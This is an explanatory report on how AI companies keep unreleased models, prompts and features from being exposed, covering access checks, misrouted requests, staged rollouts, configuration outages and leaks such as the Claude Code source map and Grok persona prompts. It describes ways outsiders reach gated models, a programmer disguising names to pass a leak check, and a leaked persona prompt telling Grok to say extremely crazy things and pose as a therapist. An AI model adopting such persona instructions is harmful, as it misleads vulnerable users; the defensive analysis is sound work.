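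The register lists every model on the live servers, with a separate row for each entry point, such as the chat website or the API, because a model's release state can differ between them. Each row gives that state (unreleased, restricted, released or retired), the callers allowed and the filters required. "Unreleased" means closed to everyone, and "restricted" means that only staff or partners may test the model. For example, on June 5, 2026, GitHub retired GPT-5.2 from most of its Copilot programming assistant but kept it for code review (GitHub, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated*, 2026). GPT-5.5 also changed state at different times in different places. Nearly 200 partners tried it before launch. On April 23 it opened to paying users in ChatGPT and Codex but not in the API, which OpenAI said needed "different safeguards". In September OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT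 and Codex on October 14 (IT之家, *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线*, 2026).

The server then checks the caller's entitlements, which define what the account may use. It has to base this check on the signed-in account and ignore anything the app claims about the user. Entitlements can depend on the subscription, an administrator's settings, or government restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of launching them to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, it could offer Mythos 5 again, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A company needs to be able to change entitlements across all its servers within minutes, without deploying new code.

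When the server decides whether to allow a request, it should also check that the filters are running, because they are all that separates Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1. If a required classifier is down, the server should refuse the request. Otherwise, a filter failure gives users of the public configuration something close to the restricted one.

The server also refuses the request if the row is missing, so a new model stays closed until somebody opens it. A list of blocked models would leave open any model that somebody forgot to add.

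All these refusals should have the same wording, error code and, as far as possible, response time as the reply for a model name that does not exist. If the server answers "forbidden" for `model-7` and "not found" for `model-8`, it reveals that `model-7` exists, and a program can try thousands of names this way. The server can record the real reason for each refusal in a log that only staff can read.

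### Flags in the browser and secret names

Many web apps download their feature flags along with the page. The browser receives a line such as `show_new_model: false`, and the page's code leaves that model out of the menu. The flag has no effect on which models the server will run. Because the page is on the user's computer, anyone can open the browser's developer tools and change `false` to `true`, or copy an ordinary request and put another model's ID in it.

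A flag can work as an access gate if the server evaluates it on each request for the signed-in account. The server must treat the flag as off when it is missing or the flag service is down. The invented bot's program began treating a missing setting as on. If that setting had controlled access to a model, the error would have opened the model to everyone. Permission to change the flag needs the same protection as permission to launch, because moving a setting from 1% of users to 100% takes seconds and releases the model.

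An ordinary model ID gives very little protection, since anyone who has used GPT-5.4 can try GPT-5.5. Miller reports that outsiders found Anthropic's Mythos Preview partly by guessing its address from the company's naming habits. Hard-to-guess names give some protection. If a company adds 16 random letters and digits to an ID, there are about 8 × 10²⁴ possibilities, and trying them all at a million guesses per second would take about 250 billion years.

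People rarely need to guess, however, because model names appear in the tools that staff and customers use. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in February 2026 an OpenAI employee accidentally revealed GPT-5.4 in a screenshot of the Codex menu, and that an engineer named it in a proposed change to public code. 新智元's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) reports that in the autumn a Codex user posted a usage breakdown that attributed 19.8% of the account's use to `gpt-6.2-astra`, a model OpenAI had not yet launched. A random ID could have leaked in the same ways. If the server has no other check, the ID is in effect a password that everyone shares and that tools print in menus, logs and bills. Random names are worth using to hide the existence of especially sensitive models, but the server still has to check whether the caller may use them.

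### A test of who can reach what

A company can test the check by sending requests that the check should refuse. Suppose the live servers have 12 models that the public may not use yet. The company sets up five test accounts or sessions: a signed-out visitor, a free user, a paying user, a partner with early access and an employee. There are four entry points: the chat website, the phone app, the programming tool and the API. Trying every model as every caller through every entry point takes 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 requests.

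Employees may test eight of the models, A to H, on the website and in the programming tool. Employees and the partner may call three others, I to K, through the API. Only a small safety team may use model L, a helpful-only variant, and only through a separate internal system, so all 20 requests for it should fail. The table lists the models that should answer.

| Caller | Website | Phone app | Programming tool | API |
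|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-out visitor | none | none | none | none |
| Free user | none | none | none | none |
| Paying user | none | none | none | none |
| Partner | none | none | none | I–K |
| Employee | A–H | none | A–H | I–K |

Of these requests, 22 should get an answer and the other 218 should get the standard error. A script has to send them straight to the server, because clicking through the menus would test only which models the menus show. On the website, the script should also try each model ID in the web address, which is how people reached o1.

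The script needs two sets of control requests, with 20 in each. The first set uses a model name that does not exist, and the 218 refusals must match the error it returns. The second set uses a public model, which should answer every caller who has access to it. Without the second set, an expired test account would have all its requests refused, which would hide a real flaw in the access check. For the 22 permitted requests, the script also sends a harmless phrase that the filters are set to block, to confirm that the filters are running.

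The 12 IDs should come from a list of the models loaded on the servers. If they come from the register, the test can't find a model that somebody deployed without registering it. The list of entry points needs the same care. Useful Machines, citing a post by Willison, notes that developers could use GPT-5.5 in their own programs through tools linked to Codex before its API opened. OpenAI seemed happy with that, but a team that assumed outside programs couldn't reach the model would have been wrong.

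The company should run the test on every change to the register, the routing or the apps before the change reaches the public. It should also run the test on a schedule, since people forget to report changes. An hourly test would find a two-hour opening like o1's, but only about a third of 20-minute openings like Kingfall's. A test every ten minutes would find both. The requests can be very short, so the test needs little computing power.

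### What strict checks cost

The safest place for an unreleased model is a separate system that public traffic cannot reach. Companies can keep early experiments and helpful-only variants there permanently, but a model close to launch has to move out of it for final trials with partners and real users. Outside testers may also need access, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they tested a version of o1 before its release. Moving the model later shortens the period in which a mistake can expose it, but leaves less time to find problems before launch.

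Strict checks also lock out people who should have access. During the launch of GPT-5.5, some Codex users got intermittent "not found" errors, according to a status notice from OpenAI. In July, a user who tried GPT-5.6 saw "unknown model gpt-5.6-sol" and started from that error in *Codex desktop*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, to ask that the app explain why the model was unavailable. The reply was that OpenAI was rolling the model out gradually and that it might not have reached the user's workspace yet. Once a company has announced a model, a vague error only makes more work for customer support. The company can instead tell users that their account doesn't have access yet, and keep the uniform error for models whose existence is still secret.

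Inside the company, the delay affects engineers who want a colleague or a partner to try something that afternoon. If each request takes days, they will look for a way around the check, perhaps by sharing an account or opening the model to all staff. A quick, narrow exception is safer. The engineer names the person, the model and the entry point, a second employee approves the request, and the permission expires after a day or a week. Access to a helpful-only variant should still go through a slower approval by the team responsible for its safety, because a tester can usually wait a day and the company can't take back what an outsider has already got from the model.

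## Releasing a change in stages and checking where requests go

A user who is authorized to use a model can request it by its correct name and still get an answer from a configuration that the company has not released. The access check doesn't prevent this because the request is permitted. The error happens afterward, when the software that distributes requests among many servers sends this one to the wrong kind of server.

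### How a request reaches the wrong servers

A large AI service runs each popular model on many servers, divided into groups often called pools. All the servers in a pool should have the same configuration. One pool might handle ordinary requests for a model while another has the settings and memory for very long documents. Software called a load balancer assigns each request to a pool according to the company's rules, then usually to a server in that pool that isn't too busy.

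Suppose a rule sends requests of more than 200,000 tokens to the long-document group of servers and all others to the ordinary group. If an engineer lists a few long-document servers in the ordinary group, or gets a condition in the rule slightly wrong, short requests go to long-document servers. This causes no error, because those servers run the same model, accept the requests and return fluent answers. The app also shows the usual model name.

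Many load balancers are also "sticky", meaning they send later messages in a conversation to the server that answered the first. This saves computation, because the server may still have its work on the earlier messages in memory. As a result, a conversation that starts on the wrong server tends to stay there.

### Sonnet 4 and the long-context servers

On August 5, 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a context window of one million tokens, five times the usual limit. The error initially affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had far more than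 one because the routing was sticky, meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server.

The setup was entirely unreleased only for the first week. On August 12, Amazon launched a public preview of the longer window in Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) explains that the beta on Anthropic's own API was at first open only to certain large customers. So even after August 12, most of the affected users were getting answers from a setup that Anthropic had not opened to them.

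The dates suggest the fault spread with the new servers. Misrouting on Bedrock began on August 12, the day of the preview. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI it began on August 27, a day after the longer context window became available there. Anthropic doesn't draw this connection or explain why short requests got worse answers from long-context servers.

| Service | Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | Fix complete |
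|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 0.8% from August 5, 16% in the worst hour | September 16 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Up to 0.18%, from August 12 | September 18 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004%, from August 27 | September 16 |

Anthropic first deployed corrected routing on September 4 and took two more weeks to deploy it everywhere, including on Bedrock. The Bedrock date comes from FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* (2025). In a September 9 status notice, part of Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company said the problem was resolved and had ended on September 4. That date was too early for any user whose requests still went through uncorrected routing.

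### Why it took weeks to find

The effect of a 0.8% routing error on users depends heavily on whether the routing is sticky. If the load balancer chose a server afresh for each request, a user sending 50 requests would have a chance of 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%, of having at least one misrouted, and most affected users would have exactly one. If those requests were instead split into five conversations of ten messages, each staying on the server where it started, the chance of being affected would fall to 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 4%, but anyone affected would get at least ten answers in a row from the wrong server.

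For 1,000 users who send 50 requests each, the numbers are:

| How long the routing sticks | Users affected | Misrouted requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 331 | 1.2 |
| For a conversation of 10 messages | 39 | 10 |
| For all 50 messages | 8 | 50 |

In every row, 400 of the 50,000 requests go to the wrong servers. But eight people who are certain that the model has got worse are easy to dismiss when 992 others have noticed nothing. Anthropic received contradictory reports like these, and in early August it could not tell them from the usual level of complaint. A wave of complaints also doesn't always have a single cause. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that when OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar reports that autumn, it found several small issues and gradual shifts in behaviour but no large cause.

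Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Averages also hide a small group of bad servers. Suppose the ordinary servers answer 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones only 60%, a very large difference. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score drops from 80% to 79.84%. A tester would need about a million questions before the change and another million after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take about 80 questions for each. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and gave this routing error as an example of what they should catch. The tests will catch such errors much sooner if the company splits the results by server group.

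Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine many of the bad exchanges.

Two other bugs, which arrived with updates on August 25 and 26, added confusion by producing different symptoms at different rates. On August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, Anthropic published a notice blaming poor answers from Claude Opus 4.1 on an update it had already reversed. The notice is copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, which looked routine, and people who had read the notice already had another explanation.

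InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Hearn was struck by the "apparent absence of unit tests" (small automatic checks on single pieces of code) and by Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations. He was writing about one of the other bugs, but his criticism fits the routing error even better, because a script can check with certainty whether a 500-token request went to the long-context group, while the quality of an answer is hard to measure.

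### What a staged rollout can catch

Anthropic already released changes to small "canary" groups first. A staged rollout like this widens in steps, for example from 1% of users to 10%, 50% and then 100%, with a wait and a check at each step. Companies usually choose the first 1% by running each account number through a fixed formula, so the same people stay in the trial and their conversations don't switch between versions.

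Releasing a change in stages limits how many requests a fault can affect. If a service handles a million requests an hour and runs a faulty change on 1% of them for one hour, the fault affects 10,000 requests. If the service runs the change on all requests for 16 hours, the fault affects 16 million. xAI's July 2025 update to Grok stayed live for that long.

A small trial, like a small set of test posts, is much worse at finding rare failures than common ones. After 3,000 trial requests with no bad output, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. For a service with 10 million requests a day, that is up to 10,000 bad answers daily. An hour with 10,000 requests and no bad output would lower the limit to about 3,000 a day. Both figures assume that a person or an automated check would recognise a bad answer, and that the trial requests resemble the rest.

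An early stage of a release may miss a fault that needs time to develop. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 affected only sessions idle for over an hour, so a one-hour trial would have given it little chance to appear. Anthropic also had trouble reproducing the bug because an internal experiment was running on its servers and a separate change to the display hid the bug in most sessions. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets. It has also promised "soak periods", in which changes that might make Claude less capable wait before going further.

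A staged release can miss a fault if the faulty code never runs during it. Google Cloud released a new check on customers' quotas region by region, starting on May 29, 2025, without trouble. The faulty code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy data, and none existed yet. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the system, and Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds. Servers crashed in every region, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025). Google said it would have found the fault in staging, its test copy of the live system, if it had put the new check behind a feature flag. OpenAI was among the many companies affected, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

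On a service with 100 million users, a 1% trial of an unreleased model gives it to a million people, some of whom will post about it or try to misuse it. The trial can't replace safety tests, because it only reduces how many people are exposed to a danger the tests missed.

### Configuration files that skip the stages

Many companies release new code in stages but send new settings to every server at once. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, had two large outages within three weeks after sending out settings this way. Cloudflare estimates that about 20% of websites use its services, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

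On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions in a database (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a program queried that database to build a file of traits that help to recognise bots, then sent the file to every machine in the network. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it had room for 200. After the change, the query returned duplicates that pushed the file over this limit, and the software crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The outage affected services including X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025).

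Cloudflare had been making the database change gradually. Some queries reached updated parts of the database and produced a bad file, while others still produced a good one. Each file went to the whole network, so the network kept failing and recovering, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. The gradual change therefore gave the network no protection and made the cause harder to find.

The second outage, on December 5, began during a staged rollout of a larger memory buffer for inspecting web requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so engineers switched it off through a system that updates all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles (Cloudflare, 2025). Switching the tool off had looked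 safe because the tool played no part in serving customers. Automated alerts came three minutes after the change went live. If the change had stayed on 1% of the servers for five minutes, the alerts would probably have come before it spread to the rest.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with monitoring and automatic reversal, as it did with code. A server that receives a file it cannot read now keeps using the last good one. If it has none, the bot filter "fails open", meaning Cloudflare lets traffic through without checking it for bots. That is sensible for visitors to a website, but an AI company should not let its misuse filters fail open. It can safely keep using the last good version of a filter if it has tested that version with the current model.

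AI companies have had similar outages. In July 2025, an OpenAI engineer entered an invalid value in a configuration that several services shared, and a small share of ChatGPT users got errors for 55 minutes. OpenAI promised in *Elevated Error Rate on ChatGPT* (2025) that critical changes to the affected service's configuration would go to one cluster of servers first and stop automatically if availability fell. This did little to protect its other services. In February 2026, a change to how its systems look up feature flags passed internal tests and then broke logins on the live service, according to OpenAI (2026).

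On July 14, 2026, a change to OpenAI's web routing sent far more ChatGPT traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity, overloading it and causing errors for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) plans to limit how much traffic can move at once during a staged rollout and to show engineers the likely impact before they confirm a change. There is no sign that the overloaded servers ran anything unreleased. If they had, and if they had been able to handle the load, the same mistake would have released it to a large share of users without causing any errors.

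Checks that require all changes to be released in stages also need testing. Google Cloud had such checks, but in May 2025 they failed to trigger when a configuration change wrongly turned off a feature flag, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). A company can test its checks by regularly submitting a harmless change marked for immediate worldwide release and confirming that the system rejects it.

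### What to record for each request

Outages are comparatively easy to notice because requests fail. Cloudflare's first automated test detected the November outage within three minutes. Misrouted requests succeed, so an AI company needs a record of which model configuration answered them.

The fingerprint of the assembled prompt can grow into a fingerprint of the whole configuration. The answering server combines the identifiers of its weights, prompt template, settings, tools and filters into one short code, and writes the code to a log with every answer. An entry for a misrouted request might look like this:

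```
model requested         model-4
request length          1,840 tokens
rollout stage           none
prompt version          212
expected group          standard
answering group         long-context
expected fingerprint    44d0-be02
actual fingerprint      9f3c-71ab
```

The server has to compute the fingerprint from what it has loaded. If the load balancer supplied it, the log would show only the request's intended destination. The expected values also have to come from a list, separate from the routing logic, of which configurations may answer which kinds of request. In the Sonnet 4 case the routing logic was wrong, so a check against it would have missed the error.

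If a service handled a million requests an hour and sent 0.8% of them to the wrong servers, a log of each request's intended and actual destination would show 8,000 mismatches within the first hour. With such a log, Anthropic could have seen its routing problem on August 5. Engineers could have searched the log without reading anyone's conversations, since it contains no text from users. When a customer complained, they could have looked up which servers had answered. Outsiders can only use a model's replies to judge which model they got.

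The log can also show differences between servers in the same group. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that in January 2026, a configuration mismatch between servers made the load balancer overload some of them, causing users about two hours of problems over two days. If every server in a group should have the same fingerprint, a program can check for any that differ before traffic arrives.

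Servers with identical configurations can still behave differently, for example because one type of chip calculates something wrongly. During a rollout the company therefore has to compare behaviour as well:

| Measure | Compare with | Stop the rollout if |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration fingerprint | The approved list for that kind of request | One request has the wrong fingerprint |
| Prompt version | The version approved for this stage | Any other version appears |
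| Server group | The planned share of traffic | The new group gets clearly more than its share |
| Refusal rate | Unchanged servers in the same hour | The rates differ by more than chance explains, in either direction |
| Quality score | The same test questions on unchanged servers | The score falls by a set amount in two runs |

### When to stop automatically

Suppose a model normally refuses 2% of requests, and a company compares 10,000 requests in the trial group with 10,000 on unchanged servers. It expects about 200 refusals in each group, and the difference between the two counts will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 20. If a safety filter fails to load in the trial group and refusals there fall to 100, the difference is five standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. The company has to watch for falls as closely as for rises, because users complain about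 too many refusals but rarely about too few. Both sets of requests should come from the same hour, since people ask for different things at night than during the day.

The thresholds can't be too tight. A program that checks ten measures every five minutes makes 2,880 checks a day. If it stops the rollout whenever a measure is off by three standard deviations, it will raise roughly eight false alarms a day, and engineers will soon ignore them, as Knight Capital's staff ignored their 97 emails. At four standard deviations, it will raise one about every five or six days. Fingerprints and prompt versions don't vary by chance, so a single mismatch is enough to stop the rollout.

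People can take a long time to decide to reverse a change. In Google Cloud's outage of May 2025, monitoring alerted engineers 45 minutes after the trouble began, but they did not start to reverse the change until more than six hours later. The rollout software should return traffic to the old configuration automatically, and people can investigate afterwards.

A rollback also has to keep the faulty version from coming back. On July 25, 2026, OpenAI's engineers reversed an incompatible configuration that had disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex for about 50 minutes. Their block on that configuration failed because of a bug, and an automated deployment reinstalled it about an hour and a half later, according to OpenAI (2026). A block would be harder to bypass by accident if every server checked a configuration's fingerprint against a list of blocked versions before loading it.

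The usual objection to these precautions is that they take too long. Cloudflare sends out its bot file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and an AI company that discovers an exposed model can't wait a day to close access to it. Routine updates can go through stages of a few minutes each, which is long enough to catch a crash. Closing access to a model everywhere at once is a reasonable exception, but an emergency switch needs testing too. The switch that caused Cloudflare's December outage had worked in several earlier incidents, but engineers had never used it on that type of rule. An AI company should try its own switch in advance on test servers, with every kind of model and filter it might have to turn off.

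## Keeping unreleased material out of packages, web pages and content systems

Access checks and routing rules protect only what stays on a company's servers, because the company cannot control who reads a file once a user has it. Unreleased material also leaves those servers in the programs people install, the web pages they load and the files staff upload for the company's website.

### What users can read on their own machines

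A browser has to download a page's code to run it. Programmers usually "minify" this code first, using a tool that removes comments, shortens names and packs many files into a few. Minified code is tedious to read, but it keeps every piece of text that the program needs. *Turned off source maps?* (Abbi Labs, 2026) lists feature flags, page addresses and checks for administrators among the things anyone can find in minified code with the browser's search box. Phone apps and installed programs can also be unpacked, though this takes a little longer. If a page stores a chatbot's prompt so that the browser can send it with the user's message, the prompt is public too.

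Many teams check only their source code repository for leaks, but users receive the build, the files that a tool generates from that code. KeyDrift's *Clean repo, leaky build* (2026) explains how a project can pass every repository scan while its live site exposes a working key. The code may contain only a placeholder, which the build tool replaces with the real value. KeyDrift sells a scanner for builds, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is right about the mechanism. A model's code name can leak in the same way.

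Source maps expose more than minified code does. Suppose a programmer at an invented company writes two lines for an unfinished feature:

```
// Nightjar: partners only until the May launch
if (NIGHTJAR_ENABLED) startBackgroundAgent();
```

The team hard-codes `NIGHTJAR_ENABLED` as false in the public build, so the second line can never run. The build tool normally deletes that line along with the comment, leaving no trace of Nightjar in the minified code. But the same build produces a source map, a debugging file that usually contains the full text of the original files. Anyone who gets it can read the comment, the flag and the launch month.

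### The Claude Code source map

Anthropic distributed Claude Code partly through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On March 31, 2026, it published version 2.1.88 there with a 59.8 MB source map in the package. The map led to about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. According to VentureBeat (2026), Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, announced the find on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time with a link to the code.

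Anthropic withdrew the version, but by then other people had put the code on GitHub. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks (copies of a project under other users' accounts), which the company could not recall.

Anthropic released half a million lines of its code, which its statement described as "some internal source code". The statement, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, said the release had included no sensitive customer data or credentials. It called the error "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

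The code contained dozens of flags for features that appeared finished but had not shipped. One such feature, Kairos, would keep Claude Code working in the background while the user was away, and would use the idle time to merge and correct its notes from earlier sessions. Another, Ultraplan, would send long planning jobs to Anthropic's servers. The code also included comments about unreleased models. According to one comment, the eighth version of a model called Capybara had a false-claim rate of 29–30%, compared with 16.7% for the fourth. That looks like a serious regression, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how the company measured the rate.

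The code names were easy to misread. Both VentureBeat and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* described Capybara as a variant of Claude 4.6. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, points out that a draft announcement leaked a few days earlier used the name for a new class of model above Opus.

Outsiders gained much less that they could use. The package contained no model weights. The flags for unshipped features were fixed at false in the published build, so a user could not turn them on by editing a setting. A programmer with the source code could change a flag to true and build a private copy, in which features that run entirely on the user's computer might work. Anything that needs Anthropic's servers, such as a request to Capybara, would still have to pass the server's access check.

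The leak probably revealed code for unreleased features that was not in the minified program, because the build tool would normally have deleted it. It also revealed comments, which minified code does not have. This material showed competitors what Anthropic planned to do next. Some people thought the reaction was overdone, including a commenter quoted by InfoQ, who argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it in minified form and that the prompts were in the program as plain text. That is largely true of the features that had shipped.

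### What the packaging error was

Accounts differ on how the source map got into the Claude Code package. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* mentions an open bug in Bun, the tool that Anthropic uses to build Claude Code. InfoQ says that Bun makes source maps unless a programmer turns them off.

The best source on the cause is Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* takes its title from his explanation on X. He also denied that Bun was involved and called the cause a developer error. Bun may have generated the source map, but programmers routinely generate source maps and keep them on their own machines. The error happened between the build and publication to npm, when no person or program removed the file or stopped the release.

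Cherny did not say what the manual step was. NodeSource assumes that somebody failed to add a rule to the list of files that npm should leave out. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not published the list.

Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX who reviewed the leak for Nolan, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Nolan that this had not happened. If Anthropic is right, the problem is more serious, because its normal safeguards failed to stop the release of a debugging file of nearly 60 MB.

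Anthropic may also have mistakenly left its cloud storage open to the public. According to Axios and InfoQ, the map pointed to a zip archive of the source code in that storage, which anyone could download. The security company Penligent notes that other people said they had rebuilt the code from the map itself. Both accounts can be true, since a map can contain the original text and also point to another copy. The storage service, Cloudflare's R2, keeps files private by default. If outsiders could download the archive, somebody had made that storage public, and a better packaging rule would not have closed it. Anthropic's statement mentions only the packaging.

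Anthropic had made a similar error before. Nolan reports that in February 2025 an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and showed how the tool connected to the company's internal systems. Anthropic also took that version down, but at least one Hacker News user had already extracted the code from the source maps. InfoQ cites reports that the 2026 leak was the third of its kind. The SEC's criticism of Knight Capital for its narrow repairs seems to apply here too. After the 2026 leak, Cherny said the team had improved the automation and more changes were coming.

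### The Grok persona prompts

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions behind characters such as a romantic anime girl named Ani, a doctor, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist". The conspiracist's prompt told the model to "say extremely crazy things" and to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions. The therapist's prompt had Grok respond like a real authority on mental health, while the page users saw warned that Grok was "not a therapist", according to iwirednews' *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025).

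It is not clear how much of this was unreleased. Social Media Today counted Ani, Valentine and two versions of a red panda called Rudy as released, and described the doctor, the therapist and the conspiracist as still in development. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* called them prototypes. But TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* describes "Conspiracy" and "Unlicensed Therapist" personalities that Grok's voice mode had offered since February, and Common Sense Media's review for parents, *Grok and @grok on X*, also lists conspiracy and therapist modes. Some of the prompts probably belonged to those modes or to new versions of them, so finding them in the page's code does not establish whether xAI had released the features.

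The Claude Code leak mostly gave outsiders a description of features they could not run. But when a persona consists of little more than a prompt, anyone who has the prompt can paste it into another chatbot and get a rough copy of the character. The copy lacks the voice, the animation and any age limit or warning that xAI had planned for the original, and a model with strict safeguards may refuse the role. A leaked persona prompt therefore exposes most of the configuration, even if xAI's server would block the persona from running there.

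### Anthropic's open content store

The drafts about Capybara came from the content management system for Anthropic's website. Until March 26, 2026, anyone could retrieve unpublished files from this system without a login. Nolan asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess it, and Pauwels found close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages. Uploads were public unless someone marked them private, which nobody had done for some files.

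Most of the 3,000 items were probably harmless, since many were old banners and logos. But they included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, also called Capybara. The draft described the model as larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Other items included details of a private retreat for the heads of large European companies and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

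Anthropic closed the store after Nolan contacted it. It said the drafts did not involve its "core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". That is fair with respect to access, since the drafts gave nobody a way to use Mythos, and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April was a separate failure. But outsiders did learn that a model with unusual hacking abilities existed and that some customers already had it. Anthropic then had to confirm this on a reporter's schedule.

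The default setting caused most of the exposure. Suppose staff upload 500 confidential drafts in a year and forget the privacy setting on 2% of them. If uploads are public by default, ten drafts are open to anyone, and the staff see no sign of a mistake. With a private default, staff have to choose to publish each file, and if they forget, an image is missing from a page at launch, which somebody will notice within minutes.

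### An allow-list for packages

The same reasoning applies to software packages. npm includes everything in the project's folder unless the programmer lists what to leave out, in a file called `.npmignore`, or provides an allow-list of what to include, in the `files` field of `package.json`. InfoQ recommends using either list or checking the package's contents before publishing. The allow-list is much safer than the exclusion list, as a hypothetical case shows.

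A company sells a programming tool and has read about Claude Code, so it excludes its source code, its tests and all source maps:

```
src/
tests/
*.map
```

Some months later it upgrades its build tool. The new version also writes a compressed copy of each source map, with a name that ends in `.map.gz`. The rule `*.map` covers only names that end in `.map`, so the compressed copy goes out with the next release. With an allow-list, the company would instead have written one line:

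```
"files": ["dist/cli.js"]
```

npm adds a few files of its own accord, such as `package.json` and the README. The two lists give these results:

| File after the upgrade | Size | With the exclusion list | With the allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `package.json` | 2 KB | Public | Public |
| `README.md` | 6 KB | Public | Public |
| `dist/cli.js` | 9 MB | Public | Public |
| `dist/cli.js.map` | 40 MB | Kept back | Kept back |
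| `dist/cli.js.map.gz` | 8 MB | Public | Kept back |
| `src/models.ts` | 30 KB | Kept back | Kept back |

The exclusion list was correct when the company's programmers wrote it, but a later change to another company's software made it incorrect. No programmer at the company made a mistake on the day of the leak.

An allow-list can also be wrong, but people notice the mistake. If the tool later needs a second file and nobody adds it to the list, the program crashes when someone installs it, and a test installation before release will catch that. The list has to name individual files, because if the programmer writes `dist/`, npm packages everything in that folder, including both maps.

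### Checks on the finished package

An allow-list cannot catch everything, because some build tools can put the source map inside the program file itself. The company therefore has to look at what it is about to publish. An automated release would go through these steps:

1. Build the program on a clean machine and pack it into the archive that users will download.
2. Unpack that archive, along with any archives inside it, and compare the file names with the approved list.
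3. Stop if there is a source map, whether as a separate file or inside another one, or a link to one.
4. Stop if any file contains an internal name or a confidential prompt.
5. Stop if the archive or any single file has grown by more than, say, 10% since the last release, until a second person has approved the reason.
6. Install the archive on an empty machine and run it.
7. Publish that same archive without building it again.

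Step 7 matters because a new build may contain different files from the one that passed. For the same reason, npm's dry run, which lists what a package would contain, is useful during development but doesn't replace opening the archive. The size check is crude but takes very little effort. In the invented case, the package grows from 9 MB to 17 MB, and a person who sees that increase will ask why, even if they have never heard of a source map. Claude Code's source map should have exceeded any reasonable size limit.

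Searching a build for internal names is difficult because harmless words can trigger false alarms, which programmers may find ways around. The leaked code suggests that Anthropic already ran such a search. Claude Code had an unreleased virtual pet called Buddy, and a programmer had written the names of its possible species as numeric character codes, apparently to get them past the check. Anthropic gives its models animal code names, so the name of a pet species could match one. If programmers can disguise a harmless word to pass the check, they may do the same with a word that matters. They need a quick way to request an exception, and the company needs code names that nobody would write for any other reason. The list of names is itself confidential, so it should be kept in the release system rather than the project's folder, where it might end up in the package.

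### Keeping flags, prompts and drafts on the server

The surest way to keep unreleased material out of a package is to build the package without access to it. For a chatbot's persona, the browser needs to send only a number identifying the persona. The server checks whether the account may use that persona and then adds the prompt itself, so the text never reaches the browser. Similarly, the server sends only the flags for features the account can already use. On a website, the code for an unreleased feature can sit in a separate file that the server gives only to signed-in staff.

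Installed programs are harder to handle because everybody gets the same file. The company can make a second build for staff that includes the unreleased features, but employees then test something other than what the public gets. Anthropic wanted less of that after the Claude Code bug of March 2026. A reasonable compromise is for staff to use the public build for daily work and the internal one only when trying an unreleased feature.

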